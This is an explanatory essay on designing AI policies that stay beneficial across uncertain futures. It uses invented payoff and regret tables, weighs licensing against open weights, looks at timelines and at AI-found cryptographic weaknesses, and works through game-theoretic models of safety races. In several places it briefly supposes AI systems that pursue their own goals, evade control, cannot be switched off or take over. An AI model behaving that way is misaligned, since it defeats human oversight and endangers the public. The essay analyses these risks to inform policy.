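# Why AI policies that help in one scenario can harm in another, and how to design robust and adaptive ones

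## The problem: one policy, several futures, opposite effects

AI policy covers the laws, government programmes and company rules that shape how people develop, release and use artificial intelligence. People who write these policies have to guess at the future, because a rule drafted now will apply to systems that do not exist yet. If they guess wrong, a policy that would have helped in the future they expected may waste effort or even do harm.

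The MONITOR Act, now before the US Senate, is an example. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a news release on Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced AI model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones.

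Whether licensing helps depends on how AI develops. If advanced systems become very capable and hard to control, limiting who can build them to a few organisations is useful, because a government can monitor a handful of firms but not thousands. But AI may instead develop as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that arrive over decades and people in control throughout. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defends this second view, which it calls "normal technology". It classes licences, like export controls, as nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. If AI is a normal technology, the essay argues, such limits do harm because they concentrate the market, and when many products run on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them. The same limits might still help to contain a superintelligence. The essay argues that the effects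 are reversed for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models help if AI is a normal technology but might do harm if it becomes superintelligent. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US administration was considering limits on open-weight models and most of the industry was objecting.

A *policy* is any course of action that a government or company could choose, including doing nothing. A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of how AI and the world around it could develop. An *outcome* is the result of a policy in a scenario. A *sign reversal* occurs when a policy's net effect is positive in one plausible scenario and negative in another, as is the case for licensing if the essay is right.

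### A change in size and a change in sign

Nearly every policy does more good in some futures than in others, which is not a serious problem in itself. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which argues for testing policies against detailed stories of the future, gives the example of strict liability, a law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In the story, an American company has built a system that may be pursuing its own goals, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company presses on, it may lose control of the system; if it shuts the system down, it gives up its lead. The liability law may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it has little bearing on this decision. It matters more where the main danger is malicious use, because courts are still there to enforce it. The law's benefit is therefore smaller in the first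 scenario, but in this account it does not become a harm.

If the liability law helps less than an official expected, the official can add a stronger measure. A sign reversal, where a policy meant to help does harm instead, is worse because the damage grows with the effort put into the policy. If licensing does net harm in the future that occurs, a well-funded licensing office with strict inspectors will do more harm than a negligent one.

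According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, restrictions also need increasingly harsh enforcement to keep working as training gets cheaper and capabilities spread. A regulator who sees the limits failing will be tempted to tighten them, and in a world where AI is a normal technology, each tightening adds to the concentration that was already causing harm.

### An illustrative payoff table

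A small table illustrates the reasoning with invented numbers. Each number is a policy's net benefit compared with no new policy, in arbitrary units, so doing nothing scores zero in every scenario.

The columns are three scenarios. In G, progress is gradual and people keep control. In M, misuse is widespread, with people using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or worse. In L, the most advanced systems are hard to control. The rows are policies. "Restrict" means nonproliferation policies such as licences or a ban on open weights, and "Open" means deliberately spreading powerful models. "Build capacity" means reporting duties, testing and emergency powers that a government holds in reserve.

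| Policy | G: gradual progress | M: widespread misuse | L: hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −30 | +15 | +40 |
| Open | +30 | −10 | −50 |
| Build capacity | −5 | +10 | +10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No policy is best in every column. Open scores highest in G, and Restrict scores highest in M and L. No policy can be ruled out as dominated either, since that would require another policy to do at least as well in every column and better in at least one. Build capacity comes close to dominating doing nothing, and fails only because of the −5 in G, which is the cost of reports and tests that turned out not to matter. That score is debatable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes transparency measures as helpful for reducing risk whatever AI becomes. Anyone who believes that of the whole Build capacity row would change the −5 to zero or more, and the policy would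 then dominate doing nothing.

Build capacity also reverses sign, but its loss of 5 in one column against gains of 10 in the others looks like an insurance premium, and few people would worry about it. The reversals that matter are those with large gains in some columns and large losses in others.

If effects grow in proportion to effort, doubling Restrict yields −60 in G, +30 in M and +80 in L. Combining half of Restrict with half of Open yields 0, +2.5 and −5, which is almost the same as doing nothing. Real half-measures may not add up so neatly, but the arithmetic fits the essay's warning that compromise, the natural instinct of policymakers, is unlikely to work here.

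### Regret

The payoff table shows how well a policy does. *Regret* measures how much better one could have done: it is the gap between what a policy yields in a scenario and what the best available policy would have yielded there. In G the best policy is Open, at +30. Restrict yields −30, so its regret is 30 − (−30) = 60. In M the benchmark is Restrict's +15, and in L it is Restrict's +40. The same subtraction in every cell gives:

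| Policy | Regret in G | Regret in M | Regret in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | 0 | 25 | 90 |
| Build capacity | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 15 | 40 |

Build capacity is not the best policy in any scenario, but it never falls more than 35 short of the best. Restrict can fall 60 short and Open 90. Doing nothing can fall 40 short, so a small change to the invented numbers could put it ahead of Build capacity. People also disagree about which decision rule to use, including whether to compare policies by their largest regret.

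In policy discussions, a *no-regret measure* is one that people expect to help, or at least not to harm, in every scenario they consider. Such a measure can still have regret in the technical sense. For example, doing nothing causes no harm in any scenario in this table, but its regret in L is 40.

The table also simplifies by lumping many different worlds into each column. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that coarser columns make it easier to say something credible about how likely each one is, but harder to put a single value in each cell. For example, "hard to control" could mean a system that occasionally ignores instructions or one that nobody can switch off, and +40 cannot be right for both.

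The other simplification is that the choice of policy (the row) doesn't affect how likely each future (the column) is. Helgeson notes that decision theorists commonly require this when they set up a problem, but it may not hold for AI policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that nonproliferation-style safety measures tend to give AI systems and their developers more autonomy, access and resources, and so increase the danger they are meant to reduce. If so, Restrict makes L more likely, which the table cannot show. The usual solution is to define the columns by facts that no policy can change, such as how technically difficult advanced systems are to control, and to account for everything else in the cells.

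### Risk and deep uncertainty

Choosing a policy from the table would be fairly easy if the parties agreed on what could happen and how likely each possibility was. This is *risk* in the narrow sense. A roulette player faces this kind of risk, knowing the odds but not where the ball will land. The standard method is then to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up each row, and choose the policy with the highest total.

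Two advisers can reason correctly from the same table and still each recommend a policy the other considers harmful, because they disagree about the odds. If we leave out M for simplicity, and the first adviser gives L a 20% chance and G 80%, Restrict has an expected value of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 40 = −16 and Open has +14, so this adviser recommends Open. The second adviser gives L a 60% chance and G 40%, which changes the values to +12 for Restrict and −18 for Open, and so recommends Restrict.

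*Deep uncertainty* is a situation where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the scenarios are. Helgeson adds that it can also be unclear which actions will be available later and how much the outcomes are worth.

AI fits the description well. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a long record of similar events, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do in the rules of the game, and that their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasters also disagree about timing. In a discussion of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), panelists' estimates of when it would arrive varied widely, although several noted that expert timelines had been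 getting shorter. Even if everyone agreed on a date, we still wouldn't know whether the systems could be controlled.

People who agree on the odds of every scenario could still disagree about the values in the table, including whether a policy helps or harms. The table gives Restrict +15 under widespread misuse, but the Knight essay gives reason to think the value could be negative, at least for cyberattacks. AI that finds software flaws automatically has tended to help defenders more than attackers, so limiting who may have it could leave defenders worse off. The essay also says more generally that the direction of AI policies' effects is uncertain, not only their size.

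*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two ways policymaking goes wrong under these conditions. One is gridlock, where the parties cannot agree on assumptions and so agree on nothing. The other is overconfidence, where a plan relies on a single forecast and fails when the future differs from it. In the table, gridlock corresponds to the bottom row, which is 40 worse than the best policy in L. Overconfidence corresponds to choosing Restrict or Open after looking at only one column.

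### Robust and adaptive policies

There are two broad responses, and they combine well. A *robust policy* does acceptably well across a wide range of scenarios, even if it is best in none. "Build capacity" is the obvious candidate in the table, if a loss of 5 in G counts as acceptable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls for policies that stay "helpful, or at least not harmful" when their assumptions fail, and the −5 is a defect by that stricter standard.

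One example of a strategy that aims for robustness comes from the research organisation RAND. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prioritise measures that avert strategic disaster whichever course advanced AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. They do not propose trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it.

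An *adaptive policy* states in advance what the government will monitor and how the policy will change in response. A government might start with Build capacity, move to Restrict if tests begin to show systems evading control, and move to Open if years pass without such signs. No single row of the table can represent this, because each row is one choice made once. The government does not have to decide today which column it is in, but it must find out in time, and the trigger (the point at which it should act) is hard to set well.

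Existing policies have some of the needed parts. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt AI development or release. Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, often called responsible scaling policies, which tie a model's release to safeguards. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that these frameworks are good at controlling what one company deploys but adapt poorly to events outside it, because they lack external warning signs and responses set in advance.

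### Where the methods come from

The table of actions against possible states of the world comes from statistical decision theory. Around 1950, the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage worked out ways to choose an action from such a table without probabilities, by comparing worst cases or regret. Later theorists have refined these rules, but Helgeson notes that most of them still start with a completed table, for which someone else has already chosen the actions and scenarios.

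Regional climate forecasts are expensive and uncertain, and they may leave out what matters for a particular reservoir. Some planners of water supply and climate adaptation have therefore started from the policy and worked backwards. Helgeson retells a simplified example that Brown and colleagues published in 2012, based on the reservoirs that serve the Boston area. The policy was to leave the system as it was, and the standard was a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. The planners used a model relating reliability to annual rainfall and temperature to find the combinations at which the system would fall below 95%. This gave them two scenarios, "too dry" and "wet enough", divided at the point where the policy would stop meeting the standard. They needed climate scientists only after this step, to estimate how likely the "too dry" scenario was.

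AI policy has no counterpart to the reservoir model, and people disagree about what would count as meeting demand. The order of work carries over all the same. Someone who has to design or judge a policy that may reverse sign faces roughly these tasks:

1. Find out what the policy's effect depends on, and where it passes from help to harm. For safety rules in a race between developers, and for proposals to slow AI down, simple mathematical models can locate the crossing point.
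2. Test the policy against many futures, including ones that its supporters think unlikely.
3. Choose a decision rule that does not require everyone to accept the same probabilities.
4. Settle in advance what to watch and when to change course.
5. Keep options open where waiting will teach something, and build the capacity to use them.
6. Make commitments in stages, in a form that the parties will still honour when the conditions are met and keeping them has become expensive.

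## Finding what a policy's effect depends on: restricting or opening AI models

A policy that reverses sign does so because something it relies on is true in one scenario and false in another. The way to find the reversal is therefore to go through the policy's own reasoning:

1. Write out the causal chain from the policy to the outcome it is supposed to bring about.
2. Beside each link, write what has to be true for that link to hold.
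3. Suppose that each assumption is false in turn, leaving the rest of the chain alone.
4. Work out whether the policy now does less good, no good or net harm.

The last step needs care because a policy's harms usually continue after its benefits stop. In the payoff table, Restrict scored −30 under gradual progress (G), +15 under widespread misuse (M) and +40 where systems are hard to control (L). Suppose restriction does 30 points of harm in every column, and its benefit is 0 in G, 45 in M and 70 in L. If enforcement works half as well as planned, the benefit in M drops to 22.5 and the total becomes −7.5. Restriction breaks even in M at two-thirds of its planned effectiveness, and in L at about 43%. A critic can therefore make the case against licensing by showing that enough people get round it, without having to show that it backfires.

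### Restricting powerful models

Nonproliferation is meant to keep powerful models in few hands so that governments can watch the developers and catch dangerous systems or uses before they do serious damage. "AI as Normal Technology," a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes nearly every step of this reasoning.

| What restriction assumes | What happens if the assumption is false | Effect on the policy |
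|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot get the capability another way | Law-abiding developers bear the cost while attackers build or steal a model | Benefit shrinks, and the total may turn negative |
| A few supervised developers are safer than many | One flaw or leak exposes everyone who depends on them | Reverses |
| Attackers would gain more from access than defenders | Defenders lose tools that attackers still find elsewhere | Reverses |
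| Governments and companies use the time they gain | The capability reaches an unprepared public a little later | Cost with almost no benefit |

On the first assumption, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods, and that a well-funded state can easily afford to train a leading model. To show what goes wrong when everyone depends on one product, they cite Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms written for it spread across the world's computers. Restriction would also leave fewer people looking for problems, because only researchers inside the licensed companies would have the deep access that safety work needs.

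None of this matters much to someone who expects a superintelligence. A single point of failure is bad, but having a thousand developers is more dangerous if any one of them could build something that nobody can switch off.

### Releasing models openly

The case for openness assumes its own sequence of events. A developer publishes a model's weights, and many people run, study and adapt the model. The resulting competition stops a few companies from gaining too much power, and defenders get the same tools as attackers.

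This relies on the model remaining a tool that people control. If it doesn't, the developer can't recall it, because copies are already on other people's machines.

The case for openness also depends on defenders adopting the tools about as quickly as attackers do. This is a problem for the normal-technology view, because its main argument for slow economic change is that organisations take years to adopt anything. In a June 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip that slow process, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. So if AI spreads slowly through institutions, openness could help attackers first, even without any system escaping control. The payoff table shows this as the −10 for Open under misuse.

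The size of that loss depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already get. An open release that makes existing attacks slightly easier would probably cause a much smaller loss than one that makes a new kind of attack possible.

### When a half-measure works

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials are unlikely to succeed by mixing restriction and openness to prepare for futures that call for one or the other. A further reason, given in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that each side's view is a consistent account of how technology affects society, so anyone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They also say that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

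This is a good argument against averaging two beliefs, but a weaker one against mixing policies. Someone who thinks either view could be entirely correct can consistently prepare for both, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Whether mixing policies is worthwhile depends on how the benefits grow with effort.

Containment does little unless it covers nearly every capable developer. If a government licenses half of them while the other half publish their weights, anyone can still download a powerful model. In the invented numbers, half of Restrict would then bring 15 points of harm and no benefit, so it would score −15 in every column. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to fear this compromise, because it concentrates the market without containing anything.

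Other half-measures get most of the benefit with little of the downside. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. Suppose a limit like this achieves two-thirds of Restrict's benefit under misuse with a sixth of its downside. It would score 30 − 5 = +25 in M, which beats full restriction, and −5 in G. It would do little in L, where the danger comes from the system itself, because limiting public access to one of its skills doesn't make it easier to control.

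So a partial measure can work as a hedge when it targets one danger, doesn't need everyone to take part, and leaves most uses unrestricted. It also helps if the measure is easy to undo. OpenAI can widen access to Astra later, but a developer cannot take back published weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue openness cautiously for now and to get better at changing course in case AI develops differently.

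### The case that AI is not a normal technology

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of the normal-technology account. He observes that US growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whom many expected AI to replace. Thompson then asks what follows if the account is wrong. Earlier technologies, such as cars, could not redesign themselves, but an AI that can write its own code might build a better AI, which builds a better one in turn. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of reaching this point by 2028 at 60%. The first country to get there might gain a lasting lead in both power and wealth.

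In their June essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson, whose policy conclusion they quote. Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this compels governments to make "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, gives the *AI 2027* team's more specific reason for expecting ordinary safeguards to fail. The team, whose *AI 2027* scenario has AI taking over AI research and progress then speeding up sharply, wrote the essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. Both camps accept that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people and at lower cost. Both also say that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act on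 human values and expectations. They disagree about whether controls outside the model, such as limits on what it can access, would keep such a system in check. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these controls. The *AI 2027* team agrees that they work on weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

If that is right, every additional developer who can build strong AGI is another chance for control to fail, and there may be no opportunity to learn from the first mistake. Restriction then looks worthwhile even if it greatly reduces competition.

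Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. But they also say they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. Officials can therefore watch for self-improvement, a development both sides accept as relevant.

The camps agreed in their joint essay that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but events have already overtaken that prediction. By the end of November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had been proved with AI, and unreleased Anthropic models had found new results in cryptography. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a breakthrough should not count against them, because their claim is about how slowly capabilities change society. That defence holds up well for jobs and growth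 but is less convincing for misuse, where by their own account attackers don't have to wait for society to adapt.

### What counts as extraordinary, and how much time it buys

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson, treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. An intervention is more extraordinary if it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it burdens people not responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be. They place pre-release testing low on this scale and say that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider chip export controls modest.

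They object to the further restrictions they expect to follow. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent material. To keep a capability out of public hands, a government would have to restrict open weights, then access to commercial models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

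This reply only partly answers Thompson. It covers cyberattacks and bioweapons, where society can strengthen its defences whoever the attacker is, but it barely addresses a system that its own developer cannot control.

Much of the reply depends on one factual claim, that the public can get capabilities close to the best within "at most a few months". Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how they measured this. A lag of a few months still looked about right in late 2026, but the evidence is indirect. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter fits a short lag, but it is a warning about attackers in general, not a measurement of open-weight models. The lag may also differ between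 skills, so a regulator worried about bioweapons would need to know the lag in biology.

If the lag is a few months, a temporary limit has a small benefit, but it also does only a little harm, because legitimate users wait only a few months. The lag is a much stronger argument against a permanent limit, which would have to become harsher every year to stay effective.

The value of those months depends on the scenario. If the danger is misuse, a software company can fix a serious flaw in that time, though a hospital probably can't replace its old equipment. If the danger is loss of control, a few months help only if researchers can use them to make the system safe, or if governments can agree on a longer restriction. The people who most want restriction therefore need it to last, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider lasting restrictions the hardest to enforce.

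### If advanced AI comes soon, or late

Export controls on chips can also backfire if the critical period comes after China can make comparable chips itself. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord supposes that transformative AI (roughly, AI that doubles the rate of technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong) arrives in 2035. By then the controls may have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. Ord says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

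Most mistakes about timing are less serious because they waste effort without doing damage. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if automation comes early. Outreach to students, support for candidates in junior offices and building a safety research community in China need more time. Some of this work is useful on several timelines, since researchers who prepare for 2027 can move on to other problems if AI research hasn't been fully automated by then.

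The note asks where a given effort would have more effect, leaving aside how likely each date is. It divides impact into two products:

- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the chance that AI seizes control, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

The common argument for prioritizing work on early arrival, that the danger is greater and few others are working on it, covers only the first half of the first product. The other half is the value of a future without takeover, for which the note gives separate estimates by two of its authors. One is 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other is 0.044 and 0.068. The estimates are far apart, but both are higher for 2035, by 29% and 54%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do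 as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

According to the paper, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would plausibly clear that bar, so they should focus on early arrival. Donors should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend billions well in a year or two. For work on improving the future after takeover has been avoided, the paper tentatively favours later dates, around 2045.

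The distinction between the two products is more useful than the estimates, which are rough guesses. The authors acknowledge this and say they might have ranked 2027 first on a different day. Both sets of numbers also rely on the view that China is more likely to lead in later scenarios and that this would make the future worse.

Ord advises planning for a wide range of dates for transformative AI. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away and about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. A book or research programme that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. This calculation fits export controls less well, because a late book only wastes its writer's time, while a control designed for 2028 and still running in 2035 may have strengthened the rival it was meant to hold back.

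### The dispute over AI and cryptography

The same procedure works on a much narrower policy, a pause on one line of research. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the agency cited private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The new post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses.

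*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

The argument for a pause is that if American companies don't develop an attack on the old encryption, nobody can steal it from them, and the encryption stays safe while everyone replaces it. This works only if rivals don't find the attack themselves. If they can, a pause leaves them free to continue while the people most likely to warn the public have stopped looking.

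Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks that rivals can. The day before the joint statement, Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers should be careful in disclosing discoveries but should not slow their research, since no one can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted this argument with approval. Both companies have an interest in continuing their own research, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but these interests don't make the argument wrong. The companies also followed the advice about careful disclosure by restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods.

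Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is the best public evidence that others could repeat the work. This suggests that the discoveries came more from the general ability of recent models than from one team's insight. But both companies have exceptional models and computing power. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A rival with less computing power might need considerably longer.

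How much longer matters, because the danger ends when people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and some organisations will presumably take longer. A pause helps if theft would give a rival the attack before the vulnerable systems are replaced, but the rival's own research would not.

What the research targets also matters. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production system, so criminals had nothing to exploit, but designers of future systems learned from it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, while the world is still choosing its new standards.

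Once a weakness in an old system is known and the replacement is ready, a working attack helps defenders less, but it helps a thief a lot. The replacements still need testing, however. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is no threat at the key sizes people use, but Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics (announcement reproduced in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz, 2026). A pause on the whole field would stop this testing just as banks, browsers and governments were moving to the new standards, while a pause only on turning known weaknesses into working attacks would let it continue.

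## Calculating when safety rules help or hurt in a race between developers

A pause on cryptography research helps only if rivals don't use the time to catch up. Safety rules for AI developers have the same weakness, because precautions take time and a developer that takes them may lose to one that doesn't. At least in a simplified race, we can calculate when a rule stops helping and starts doing harm by using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

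### Careful and careless developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents one such model, in which pairs of developers race each other to complete W rounds of work. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, and the two split it if they tie. They also share a smaller income, b, from each round.

A safe developer pays c per round for precautions and works at speed 1, so it needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe developer pays nothing for precautions and works at a higher speed, s, so it needs only W/s rounds. But with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch it in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. A conditionally safe developer starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

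Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is getting a higher payoff rather than work out the best strategy themselves, and they occasionally try another strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate which behavior becomes common in the long run and whether it also gives developers the highest average payoff.

### When the prize is close

If only a few rounds remain, the prize matters so much more than the income from each round that we can ignore b, c and the inspectors. Suppose everyone is safe. Two rivals finish together after W rounds and take half the prize each, which is B/2W per round. If everyone is unsafe, they also tie, but after only W/s rounds, so each earns sB/2W per round and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for the developers as a group when

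B/2W > (1 − p) × sB/2W

Dividing both sides by B/2W gives 1 > s(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe conduct may still fail to spread, because safe developers also have to race against unsafe ones. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, who finishes first. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. The safe developer's total is therefore half a prize, and the unsafe developer's is one and a half, multiplied by s for its speed and by 1 − p for the risk. Safe conduct has the higher total when 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). Above that level of risk, safe newcomers are more likely to take over an unsafe industry than unsafe newcomers are to take over a safe one.

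If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster (s = 1.5), the boundaries are p = 0.33 and p = 0.78. Han and colleagues call the three zones innovation, dilemma and compliance. The table shows one value of p from each zone, with the payoff when every developer takes precautions set to 1.

| Disaster probability | Payoff if all are unsafe, s(1 − p) | What developers do without a rule | Effect of enforcing safety |
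|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (innovation zone) | 1.2 | Skip precautions | Payoff falls from 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.6 (dilemma zone) | 0.6 | Skip precautions | Payoff rises from 0.6 to 1 |
| 0.9 (compliance zone) | 0.15 | Take precautions | None |

The rule becomes more valuable as the danger rises towards 0.78. Just below that level, enforcement triples the payoff, from about a third to 1. Just above it, enforcement changes nothing, because recklessness is so risky that developers avoid it anyway.

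### When the prize is far off

In a very long race the prize adds almost nothing to each round, so developers weigh income against the cost of precautions. Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4 and c = 1. Two safe developers then each earn 2 − 1 = 1 per round. Whatever their speed, two unsafe developers whom nobody inspects each earn 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 when p is below 0.5.

Here developers can be too careful when p is between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.25, conditionally safe developers can compete with unsafe ones because they let an unsafe rival take the larger share for only one round. Safe conduct can therefore spread, even though below 0.5 everyone would get a higher payoff if all were unsafe. At p = 0.4, for example, developers get a payoff of 1 if all are safe and 1.2 if none are. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should encourage risk-taking in this range, for instance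 by monitoring less.

At p = 0.4, inspections that catch unsafe work half the time would cut the careless payoff from 1.2 to 0.9. Safety, with a payoff of 1, would then be the better choice, but developers would earn less than the 1.2 they could have had without inspections.

The 0.5 boundary comes from assuming that precautions take half of a developer's income. If they took a tenth, the boundary would be 0.1, and safety rules would do harm in far fewer cases.

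### Who counts, and what an early finish is worth

By these numbers, a government should accept a 20% chance of disaster to get a technology sooner. The main reason for this odd advice is that the model counts only the developers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues also test a version in which a disaster destroys a safe rival's earnings too, but it still leaves out people outside the race. In a short race, this change doesn't move the boundaries, because a safe developer who has lost to an unsafe one has no prize left to lose. In a long race, sharing the harm makes unsafe conduct more common.

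Harm to outsiders is easy to add to the model. Let D be the harm a disaster does to them, in units of the payoff when everyone is safe. The payoff when everyone is unsafe becomes s(1 − p) − pD, and safety is collectively better when p > (s − 1)/(s + D). With s = 1.5, the lower boundary drops from 0.33 to 0.2 if D = 1, and to about 0.04 if D = 10. The upper boundary stays at 0.78, because developers still ignore the harm to others. With D = 10, a rule that looked damaging at p = 0.2 is therefore well inside the range where it helps.

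Outsiders may also gain when AI arrives early, so D should compare the harm with everyone's benefits. A strict rule can still do more harm than good for a product whose failures end in a recall, because D is small, but under almost no conditions would it do so for a system that could kill many people.

The model also gives speed a lot of weight. Because it measures payoffs per round, finishing in two-thirds of the time makes the same prize worth 50% more. That makes more sense for a company that can go straight on to another race of the same kind than for a prize that comes once. If careful developers need 18 months and careless ones 12, then at an interest rate of 3% a year, getting a one-time prize six months sooner makes it worth only about 1.5% more, and the lower boundary falls from 0.33 to roughly 0.015. Someone waiting for a medical treatment might value those six months much more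 highly.

### Will developers really be careful when the danger is high?

The upper boundary depends on imitation, which requires many developers and repeated races. In a single race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), developers would have no chance to see who did well and copy them.

Suppose instead that each developer picks its best reply to its rival. A safe developer wins nothing against an unsafe rival, so it does better by skipping precautions at any p below 1. If the rival is safe, a developer does better by taking precautions once p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Above 0.67, the industry could therefore settle into a state where all developers take precautions or one where all skip them. If all are already skipping them, no developer gains by changing alone, even at p = 0.9, so a rule that moved them all together would be very valuable.

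Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a related pattern for two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed. Both firms risk losing everything whenever the leading one gets ahead of what safety researchers can handle. If that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study. If it is intermediate, racing and holding back are both stable. If it is high, holding back is stable and constant racing is not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a similar shift in a model of the United States and China, where mutual sabotage dominates until cumulative risks that could destroy both countries are included.

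Teams are less likely to act safely without rules when there are more competitors. With five teams instead of two, Han and colleagues' upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because there is a greater chance that a careless team wins. The lower boundary stays the same.

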